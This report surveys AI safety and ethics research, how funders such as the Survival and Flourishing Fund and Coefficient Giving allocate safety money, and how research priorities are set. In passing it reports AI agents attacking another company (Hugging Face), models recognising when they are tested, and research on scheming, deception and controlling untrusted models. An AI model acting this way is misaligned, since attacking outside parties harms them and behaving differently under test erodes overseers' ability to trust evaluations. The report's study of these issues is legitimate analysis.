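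Safety and ethics research overlap most on the question of how to give AI systems human values. About a third of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper takes a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, and asks whose preferences it should use. The subject also causes many of the arguments between the two fields, because some ethics researchers doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. None of the bridging papers deals with resistance to hostile inputs, a topic that appears in a fifth of the disengaged papers.

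A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked its scores by scoring 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare groups, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement was fairly low, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

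They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their scores if they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. This probably corrected some human mistakes, but the higher figures are not an independent check, since people who have just read a fluent explanation may accept it too easily.

The check on disengaged papers was also small, covering only 100. Even if the model had classified all of them correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate it would have missed about 100 papers, while the three rare groups contain only 163 in total. More than nine in ten papers would still be disengaged, so the broad finding would hold, but the counts of 59 and 32 are much less certain than they look.

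Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score shows only that a paper doesn't discuss the other field. Someone writing about fairer credit scoring has no reason to mention rogue AI. The study also covers only formal papers, while much of the hostility is on social media and in online forums.

### Funding for work on present harms

The analysis from late 2023 also found no sign of a decline in grants to AI ethics organisations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised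 more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they gave no timetable.

These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but little else. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these grants were probably already in process before the warnings of 2023. The analysis also covered only a few recipients, and its author works in AI governance, closer to the safety side of the debate.

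There seem to be no later figures for AI ethics to compare with those for safety, but safety funding has grown so fast since 2024 that the gap between the two fields has almost certainly widened. Safety has displaced ethics only if the money would otherwise have gone to ethics. Much of the safety money comes from donors who also fund global health and animal welfare, so those causes may have lost more from the growth of AI safety than work on bias has.

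A direct trade-off is more likely where one budget covers both AI safety and present harms. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, for example, funds work on the safety of models and on AI's effects on young people, and money spent on one is not available for the other. Company safety teams and government research programmes face the same choice. If safety is taking money from present harms, these organisations' budgets are where it would most likely show, but few of them publish enough detail to check.

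### Effects on policy

The evidence on policy is mixed. As evidence of displacement, the 2023 analysis noted that three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of work is reasonable if the others do their part, but the explanation is less reassuring now that Britain has removed bias from its AI institute's remit.

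In the United States, the wave of concern about extinction in 2023 did not stop politicians from acting on other harms. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the same months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both kinds of risk.

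In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that politicians have not neglected present harms. This is only one governor in one year, and a bill's passage doesn't show what else legislators might have done with their time. Still, if fear of catastrophe had taken over the agenda, the bill on catastrophic risks should have become law and the bills on fake content should have failed.

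Candidates in the 2026 midterms also concentrated on everyday harms, only weeks after the industry's leaders had warned of losing control.

Nature's claim that talk of doom weakens the case for regulation also looks doubtful now. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argued that the incidents of that summer were reason both to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Lennard's article appeared on the same day, so critics of the technology industry disagree about whether warnings of catastrophe help or hurt their cause.

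Gebru's accusation of regulatory capture is harder to assess, because it concerns what companies will gain from laws that don't yet exist. One test is whether new rules for advanced models also protect companies from lawsuits under existing law. Anthropic's Amodei has said they should not. If Congress passed a law that included such protection, people harmed by today's products would lose some of their ability to sue in exchange for rules about future products.

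Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. A regulator worried mainly about bias might make companies remove prejudiced and abusive content from their training data. One worried about a system escaping human control might think this does nothing to prevent an escape, and spend the same staff time on testing for dangerous capabilities instead.

### The reverse complaint

Some people who worry about catastrophe complain that present harms take attention away from the risks that matter most. They say that politicians who have passed a law on deepfakes may feel they have dealt with AI, and that years of argument over bias and offensive output have made "safety" a partisan word in Washington. They also think that slowing the development of powerful AI would give society more time to deal with job losses and bias, while fixing a biased hiring system would do little to prevent an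 AI takeover.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) gives a more careful argument against pushing catastrophic risks aside. He starts from a rule of risk management, for which the title is his slogan: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that rubber seals could fail in the cold.

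An existential catastrophe would kill billions of people, compared with the seven who died on Challenger. Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on what anyone should accept. Nature's editors could dismiss the danger only if they were almost certain it was below that limit, and he thinks they could not possibly have had the expertise to know. Mistakenly dismissing a lethal technology could not be undone, whereas taking precautions against a harmless one would waste some effort.

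Critics could object that this reasoning would justify stopping anything, since someone can always imagine a small chance of an enormous disaster. Price accepts that the rule needs expert judgement to limit its use. He replies that many leading AI scientists share the concern and give probabilities that are far from tiny. His rule shows that catastrophic risk deserves serious attention, but not how much of a budget should go to it. He wants people to work on both kinds of risk.

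The evidence that attention to present harms displaces attention to catastrophic ones is no better than the evidence for the opposite. Newsom's decisions in 2024 seem to fit the pattern, since he signed bills on present harms and vetoed the one on catastrophe. But he said he vetoed it because it could burden companies, hold back innovation and miss dangers from smaller models, and he didn't cite the state's attention to deepfakes as a reason. Conference papers on AI control and biological risk are rare, but that may only mean that few people chose to study those topics. Hoes and Gilardi mainly studied the effect of headlines about existential risk, so their result doesn't settle whether reading about bias makes people less worried about extinction.

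The two kinds of work can often share remedies, though both complaints assume otherwise. In 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. For instance, a law requiring companies to report serious incidents would help both a person denied benefits by a faulty system and investigators trying to find out why an agent had attacked another company.

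The late-2023 analysis concludes that the whole dispute is a distraction from a more basic one about how large each risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will regard almost any attention to it as wasted, while someone who puts it at one in ten will regard almost any other use of the time as frivolous. Better data on headlines or grants would not resolve their disagreement.

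### Proposals to join the two communities

Roytburg and Miller want the fields to share tests, meetings and methods. A joint test might require a model both to resist users who try to trick it into breaking its rules and to treat different groups of people fairly. Conferences could reserve some sessions for papers written jointly by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both groups. Safety researchers' interpretability methods might help an auditor find out why a model discriminates, and ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design might help safety researchers decide which human values a model should follow.

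The joint test is attractive, but it should have separate pass marks for fairness and security. With a single combined score, an unfair model could pass because its security was strong. Separate marks would also show where a developer can't easily meet both standards.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some cases where safeguards conflict. Some methods of reducing toxic language make a model treat marginalised groups worse, and mathematicians have proved that a system that must be both robust and private is harder to train than one that needs only one of these properties. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who suffers when they conflict. This is perhaps their most useful suggestion, since neither field can do such studies well alone.

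They make four other suggestions. Researchers could agree on what an evaluation can and can't prove, a concern in about three-quarters of the papers in the three rare groups, whichever field they come from. They could study how to release models openly without making misuse easy, which would combine safety researchers' worry about criminals with ethics researchers' worry about who controls the technology. They could study the harm that arises when many AI systems interact, which only six of the 163 papers touch on. They could also work out how public authorities with real powers might restrain competition between companies.

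Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh limit their case to shared problems and do not argue for merging the communities. Researchers with different assumptions may notice different dangers, and forcing them to agree could mean that some dangers are missed. Funding may separate the fields more than ideas do, since a researcher whose grant is for preventing catastrophe has little reason to spend a year on fair lending.

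## How funders decide which safety work to pay for

Most AI safety money goes to organisations that a funder's own staff have sought out. Much less goes through open calls, in which anyone can apply, or through the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to combine the judgements of several outside evaluators. In 2026 the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, had more money to give than its staff had time to allocate.

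### Open calls

In an open call, a funder publishes a list of topics and invites proposals. In 2025 Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. The funder's staff write the list, so they make many of the important decisions before anyone applies.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a smaller call for proposals, shows the usual steps. It offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. It described the projects the foundation wanted, such as ways to help the two great powers coordinate, and what it would not fund. Applicants with an idea ready could complete the first form in under an hour. Astralis aimed to reply within four weeks and decide within eight, and expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million.

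A call for proposals can find good people whom no grantmaker has met, but it wastes a lot of applicants' time. A round run by grantmaking.ai in 2026 gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, according to Manifund, which houses the project. If the other 548 spent five hours each on their proposals, they lost a total of about a year and a half of full-time work. BlueDot Impact takes less of applicants' time for grants of up to $20,000, with a 15-minute form and an average wait of five days. This is sensible for small grants because a bad one loses little money.

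The biggest funders rely much less on applications. Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grants through their own research, Astralis doesn't normally take unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for safety funding. These five account for about nine-tenths of the money Manifund expects funders to give in 2026.

### Active grantmaking

In active grantmaking, a funder's staff decide what the field lacks, look for someone who could build it, and help that person start. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, gave some examples of what was missing: a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for checking compliance with international agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. He said many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. An open call can't fill such a gap because the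 funder can only choose among applicants.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which seeks founders for new organisations working on catastrophic risks from AI. It publishes a list of projects it would like to fund and offers $200,000 to $2 million to get started, $2 million to $20 million for the next stage, and $20 million to $200 million or more to expand. Anyone can express interest, as in an open call, but the staff begin with an organisation they want to exist and may approach founders who had no plans to apply.

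Coefficient Giving can also move quickly when it likes a founder. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes other advantages of permanent staff. They can follow an organisation for years, discuss sensitive projects in private, and offer money on condition that the recipient does or avoids something. But a few people's view of what the field lacks can shape whole organisations, and someone outside their network may never hear that they were looking for a founder.

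### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a process with 12 part-time evaluators, called recommenders. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The donor draws similar curves showing how much they want to defer to each recommender. Software uses the curves to simulate how the money would be divided. Recommenders revise their curves as they talk to one another, and the donor can adjust the final amounts.

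A simplified example shows why this differs from taking a vote. Suppose a donor has $400,000 to divide between a research lab and a policy group, and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. The table shows how many points of value each recommender assigns to each additional $100,000 an organization receives.

| Amount | Ana: lab | Ana: policy group | Ben: lab | Ben: policy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
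| First $100,000 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Second $100,000 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Third $100,000 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ana and Ben take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. Ana starts with the lab, whose first $100,000 she rates at 9 points. Ben would also have started with the lab, but it already has its first $100,000 and he rates its second at only 4 points, so he chooses the policy group, at 7. Ana then gives the lab its second $100,000 (6 points), and Ben gives the policy group its second (5 points). Each applicant ends up with $200,000.

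If the software had averaged the recommenders' scores, the lab would have received $300,000, because its first three blocks average 8.5, 5 and 3 points, while the policy group's first two average 4 and 2.5. The S-process gives more money than averaging would to a project that one recommender strongly supports and another thinks is nearly worthless. The result also depends on how much the donor trusts each recommender. If the donor gave Ben's last turn to Ana, she would spend it on the lab, which would again get $300,000.

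Ben also benefits from going second. If he had gone first, he would have paid for the lab's first $100,000 himself, and the policy group would have ended up with only $100,000. Allocating the money in much smaller steps nearly removes this effect, but real donors have the same reason to wait for someone else to pay. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform based on the S-process, deals with this by having donors who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

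Recommenders in SFF's 2025 round were divided over MIRI. Six worked on the Main Track, and three each on smaller tracks for freedom and fairness. The Fairness Track's recommenders included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. SFF also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's curves. In total, SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, with $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. The Fairness Track and the artificial recommender gave nothing, so a panel that averaged its scores might have turned MIRI down.

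Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons, argues that the process also produces better criticism. A foundation's employees share a reputation and tend not to disagree in front of the donor, whereas recommenders with different views challenge one another. But recommenders also compete to please the donor. At Lightcone Commons, they earn 2% of the money that donors allocate on their advice, or about $900,000 in total for a $45 million round. The fee pays for careful work but may also reward recommenders for telling donors what they want to hear.

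Temporary recommenders can't do much active grantmaking either. Someone hired for three months can't spend a year helping a founder or promise that the fund will still be interested when the founder is ready. SFF has some continuity, because three to six recommenders usually return each year and a group of 30 to 40 people approves smaller, faster grants between rounds.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

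The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the Main Track would distribute $10 million to $20 million. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks were expected to be much smaller.

| Recommended by | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
| Average of all recommenders | none | $10.40M |
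| Total | $14M–$28M | $63.13M |

The Freedom Track recommended about half of all the money, almost eight times the top of its estimate. Moskovitz's money explains part of the large total, but Tallinn's $34.10 million alone would have exceeded the estimate.

This was partly predictable, since in 2025 the Freedom Track had the same estimate and recommended $13.99 million. The estimates aren't limits, and the donors decide only at the end how far to defer to each recommender. If they find the Freedom Track's recommenders most convincing, most of the money can go to that track.

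The result is also a weaker measure of support for freedom work than the name suggests, because recommenders can support applicants from any track. In 2025, applicants who asked to be considered only for freedom received just $1.11 million of the recommendations, while those who asked for both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. If recommenders supported a similar mix of applicants in 2026, the $31.22 million mostly reflects how much the donors trusted a few recommenders.

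The organisers' account of what went wrong covers delays and refused grants but doesn't explain the overshoot. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC asked a panel of outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC first told recommenders that the panel would vote and could veto grants. The panel had no such power, and SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake and attributed it to confusion inside the company.

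Ashkie also said the round had caused "backlash from some Evaluators" and delayed decisions, and that SFC had refused to handle some grants that evaluators recommended. SFC does not want to recommend work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. A company that distributes money is entitled to such rules, but applicants and recommenders needed to know about them before spending months on proposals that SFC would refuse.

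Five of the panel's nine members are anonymous, and at least three of the other four (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received recommendations in SFF's 2025 round. These organisations know the field well, but they may compete for money with the applicants they are judging. SFC keeps each member's opinions confidential, which helps members speak frankly but makes conflicts of interest harder for applicants to spot.

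One of the six Main Track recommenders criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFC had said the job would take 30 hours, but it took much longer. One task was to look over and score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each. The recommender did not read any application in full. The software turns recommenders' curves directly into grants, so a badly drawn curve can do real damage. Another recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until the critic objected.

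SFC staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications, and that proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year. Even the critic thought the grants probably did more than half as much good as a better system could have done with the same money.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams, according to Manifund. To commit $1 billion in a year, they would have to place an average of $23 million each. Muehlhauser wrote in May that a new AI grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He said that if the foundation made one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The foundation had recently extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

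The shortage is partly due to the foundation's choice to plan new organisations and recruit their founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls to free up staff for this planning and recruiting.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender, doubted that a lack of grantmakers could be holding back so much money. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could already use an extra $10 million well. SFF's temporary recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and that if good grantmaking needs much more expertise, SFF must be doing harm and should stop.

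Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or extra money might do some good there but less than the foundation's other options. It may have only recently become able to spend more, which his team could miss because it can't recheck every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting for foundation staff to consider a larger grant. He added that SFF mostly responds to applications, while his team would use most of its new staff time for strategy and active grantmaking.

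The waiting list and the infrequent checks support Alexander, since in both cases a good organisation goes without money because of how the foundation works. Coefficient Giving could give trusted grantees a modest automatic increase while they wait for a full review. But SFF's record doesn't show that temporary recommenders could safely hand out $10 million at a time. In 2025 it recommended $548,000 for METR, $289,000 for MATS, and about $2.8 million in total for four of Alexander's five organisations. A recommender can decide fairly quickly that METR deserves half a million dollars, but a $10 million grant may require an organisation to hire dozens of people, and someone should check that its managers can cope.

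Faster grantmaking brings other risks. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suggested that the field might be returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund let many individuals give away its money. Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, asked how it could avoid the mistakes of that period. Funders could help answer this by comparing the outcomes of their quick and slow grants, but none seems to have published such a comparison.

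### Depending on one large funder

When one foundation supplies more than half of the money, its staff can largely determine which kinds of work grow. An organisation they reject has few other sources of large grants. Others may adapt their plans to the foundation's tastes or avoid criticising it, though there is little direct evidence of this because organisations that do so are unlikely to say so publicly. If the foundation is wrong about a research topic, other funders may not have enough money to correct the mistake.

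A dominant funder has some advantages too. Its staff can see most of the field, so they can notice when two groups are planning the same project. It can also take a large risk on its own, as the field's dominant funder did with its $160 million grant to Irving's alignment organisation.

Smaller funders can do more good by paying for what the largest one won't. *SFF is very suboptimal* says that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, is often happy for other donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it can't. SFF tries to bring in new donors with matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025.

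New funders give applicants more choice. Astralis draws on more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years for a fund that supports individuals and young organisations anywhere in the world. The fund accepts short proposals at any time and aims to respond within 21 days. But his promise comes to only about €7 million to €17 million a year, so the fund won't replace a large grant from Coefficient Giving.

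An applicant can also get fewer independent judgements than there are funders. The head of the Transformative AI Fund evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, as do Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who were SFF recommenders in 2025. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences on its safety programme, and the former leader of that programme now works for the OpenAI Foundation. This overlap is natural when experienced grantmakers are scarce, but an applicant who fails to convince one of these people may meet the same person at the next fund.

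### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Some of the field's main donors have invested in the companies whose risks they want to reduce. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. It is unclear how much of those stakes they still hold. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are still heavily exposed to AI. The OpenAI Foundation has a clearer financial interest, because its wealth is mainly OpenAI shares. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team that makes the foundation's safety grants.

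A donor with shares in Anthropic could lose a lot of money if governments paused AI development, or if an evaluator found a serious fault in the company's models. Without realizing it, that donor might come to prefer research that makes models safer to sell over campaigns for strict laws. Applicants could be biased too, because a group that hopes for donations from Anthropic's employees has a reason to avoid criticizing the company.

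A financial interest in AI companies doesn't always deter donors from funding work that could reduce those companies' value. Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could do so. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for frontier AI companies that inspect one another's security. Other donors may be less willing to fund work that could cost them money, and outsiders rarely see which proposals a donor turned down.

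Coefficient Giving, which sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity, announced a policy on such conflicts in October 2026. By default, neither it nor Good Ventures will now keep the shares, which will go to a charity that pays for mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). For example, Coefficient Giving might invest in a start-up that sells monitoring software and also fund a think tank that wants to make monitoring compulsory. If the law passed and the start-up's shares rose, the profit would pay for mosquito nets. These investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, although nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

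The policy removes the most obvious conflict, but "by default" allows exceptions, and the policy doesn't cover everything the foundation's donors own. Coefficient Giving has also supported the malaria charity for 15 years. If the shares pay for nets that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded, it will have more money for other purposes and so still gain indirectly when the companies do well.

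Astralis has a stricter rule and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. This makes it easier for its grantees to criticise the companies, but rules out the largest new source of donations the field expects. At the other extreme, the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has directly managed their joint AI Safety Fund since 2025.

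Stan argues that the field's growing dependence on AI share prices could also weaken outside scrutiny of the companies. Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, relies on Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving, made their fortune from Facebook, so for now the concern applies more to the expected wave of donations than to Redwood's current funding.

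Chen asked people familiar with the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Claude had estimated the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had slowed down. That may be true of the most urgent research, but a slowdown would also give researchers more time for long projects, which would still need funding.

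## How researchers, companies and governments choose safety problems

Researchers tend to choose safety problems they can study cheaply and publish quickly. Companies have strong reasons to work on problems that could delay a product, and the British and American governments have shifted their focus towards threats to national security. Experts have also drawn up shared lists of priorities, but it is unclear how much these lists change what anyone does.

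### What draws researchers to a topic

A doctoral student who wants to work on AI safety usually needs a model to experiment on, an experiment that gives an answer within weeks, a result that a conference will accept, and a supervisor who knows the subject. Topics that offer all of these will probably attract more people than equally important topics that don't.

Interpretability is one of the easier safety problems to study. Researchers need to see a model's internal numbers, and companies such as Meta and Alibaba let anyone download models and inspect them. A student can switch off a few artificial neurons in a small model and check the same afternoon whether it can still add. In 2024 Google DeepMind made such work easier by releasing Gemma Scope, a free set of tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Biological risk is much harder to study. The research may require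 a laboratory, trained biologists and a frontier model without its safeguards, and the most important findings may be too dangerous to publish.

The three-conference count fits this explanation at the extremes. Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers, while biological risk has only three papers. Agent foundations, with 27 papers, also fits. A mathematician can work on it without a model or much money, but it produces few experiments.

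Researchers can study AI control and model organisms on free models with modest computing power, and the experiments are quick, yet the two topics together have only 14 papers. Both are young, so they have had less time to produce papers and mentors. The count also assigns each paper to one topic, so a paper about catching a model that works against its operators could easily be counted under monitoring instead of control. Even so, convenience alone would not have predicted so few papers.

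Mentors may matter more than the other incentives because they shape what newcomers learn. At fellowships such as MATS, the mentors' interests largely determine which projects are on offer. Some fellows later become mentors themselves, so a topic that was popular five years ago can keep growing even if its best questions have been answered. Nobody seems to have followed fellows for several years to see how many leave their first mentor's topic.

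### Money and papers out of step

A 2026 history of the field suggests that funding doesn't explain the popularity of interpretability either. It lists 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026 and includes 79 grants worth about $764 million. It sorts most of the money by topic and uses keyword searches to count preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on each topic.

The author then calculated how many papers each topic would have if every grant dollar bought the field's average number of papers. Interpretability had about 37 times that number. It had received only about $1 million in recorded grants, but the number of matching preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Scalable oversight, agent foundations and governance had fewer papers than calculated.

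The main weakness of this history is that it covers only the records its author collected. Funders have almost certainly given interpretability research more than the $1 million recorded. If the true figure were $10 million, the factor of 37 would fall to about four. About $84 million of the recorded grants had no specific topic, and some of that may have paid for interpretability. The comparison also leaves out a $50 million investment in the start-up Goodfire and the salaries that Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their interpretability teams.

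A few large entries can also change a topic's total. The history records no grants for evaluations before 2024, and then about $97 million. The budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and the EU's AI Office make up two-thirds of that, though these bodies do more than evaluate models. Governance research is undercounted because many policy researchers publish reports that a search of preprints will miss, so its funding looks less productive than it is.

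It is still believable that interpretability has many papers relative to its grant money. Universities already pay doctoral students' salaries and the models are free, so the topic can grow without many dedicated grants. A topic with this pattern isn't necessarily short of funds. Evaluating a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, takes specialist staff and secure computers, and somebody has to pay for them before the first result appears.

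### Agendas written by consensus

Several groups have tried to agree on what researchers should work on. In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries, including academics, officials and AI company staff. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight prepared a draft from existing agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British institute. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the committee revised the draft several times to keep the points most people agreed on.

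The 2025 consensus covered three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It left out policy research. A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, updated it by the same method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added society's resilience as a fourth area because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention often fails. In 2025, resilience had been a small part of the section on control.

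They also gave more weight to three problems that had grown over the year. Criminals were misusing AI more often, especially for cyberattacks and sexual images. Models that anyone can download were only an estimated three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can remove their safeguards. Some models had learned to recognise when they were being tested, and developers had begun to rely on AI to supervise other AI.

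The method they describe includes no vote and no ranking. Leaving these out probably helped people from Anthropic, Huawei, the British and Korean institutes and the campaign group ControlAI to sign the same document, but it also hides their disagreements. The 2026 agenda gives priorities for seven policy areas, from child safety to loss of control, but a funder who can afford only one area cannot tell from it which to choose.

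Some of these areas may need wider use of existing methods more than they need new research. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For example, they consider the science of preventing AI-made child abuse images fairly mature, and think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and slow adoption.

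Both Singapore agendas draw on the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. The report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies. More than 100 experts helped with *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. Companies and civil society groups reviewed a draft, but the writers made the final decisions.

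The report influences research mainly through the subjects it covers and the gaps it identifies. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, where its writers thought careful analysis would help most. They expected other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover the rest. The 2026 edition still covered jobs, cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, unreliable systems, loss of control and threats to people's autonomy.

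Unlike the Singapore agendas, the report describes some disagreements in detail. Economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs largely because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

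According to the report, AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. It called for more detailed accounts of how this could happen, and for a way to decide when a model is dangerous enough to require safeguards. Its evidence ended in December 2025, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the next edition may warn about this risk more strongly.

The report and the Singapore agendas support each other less than they seem to, because many of the same people wrote them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and helped steer both Singapore agendas. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the lead writers of the 2026 agenda, also worked on the report.

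### A survey that ranks the options

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank research topics. They divided technical safety research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025. Only 53 did, about half of them academics. Each rated areas in their own field on two scales from 1 to 5.

The importance score measured how strongly raters agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows some of the 76 areas that had enough ratings, with the number of raters in brackets.

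| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
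| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 22 | Model organisms | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 (14) | 15.70 |
| 44 | Access control for models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 65 | Robustness to small changes in inputs | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

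Practical tests and monitoring scored higher than theory, which did badly, but the exact ranks mean little with only three raters. If a fourth had given the top area a 3 for importance, its average would have dropped to 4.5 and it would have fallen to joint fourth.

The raters also differed from one area to the next, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in these areas and asked them to rate only what they knew. A high rank may therefore show that an area's researchers are optimistic about their own work, and few raters compared it with the alternatives. The $10 million limit also counted against expensive work. Raters thought access control, which stops outsiders and software from misusing a model, was very important, but they doubted that $10 million would achieve much there.

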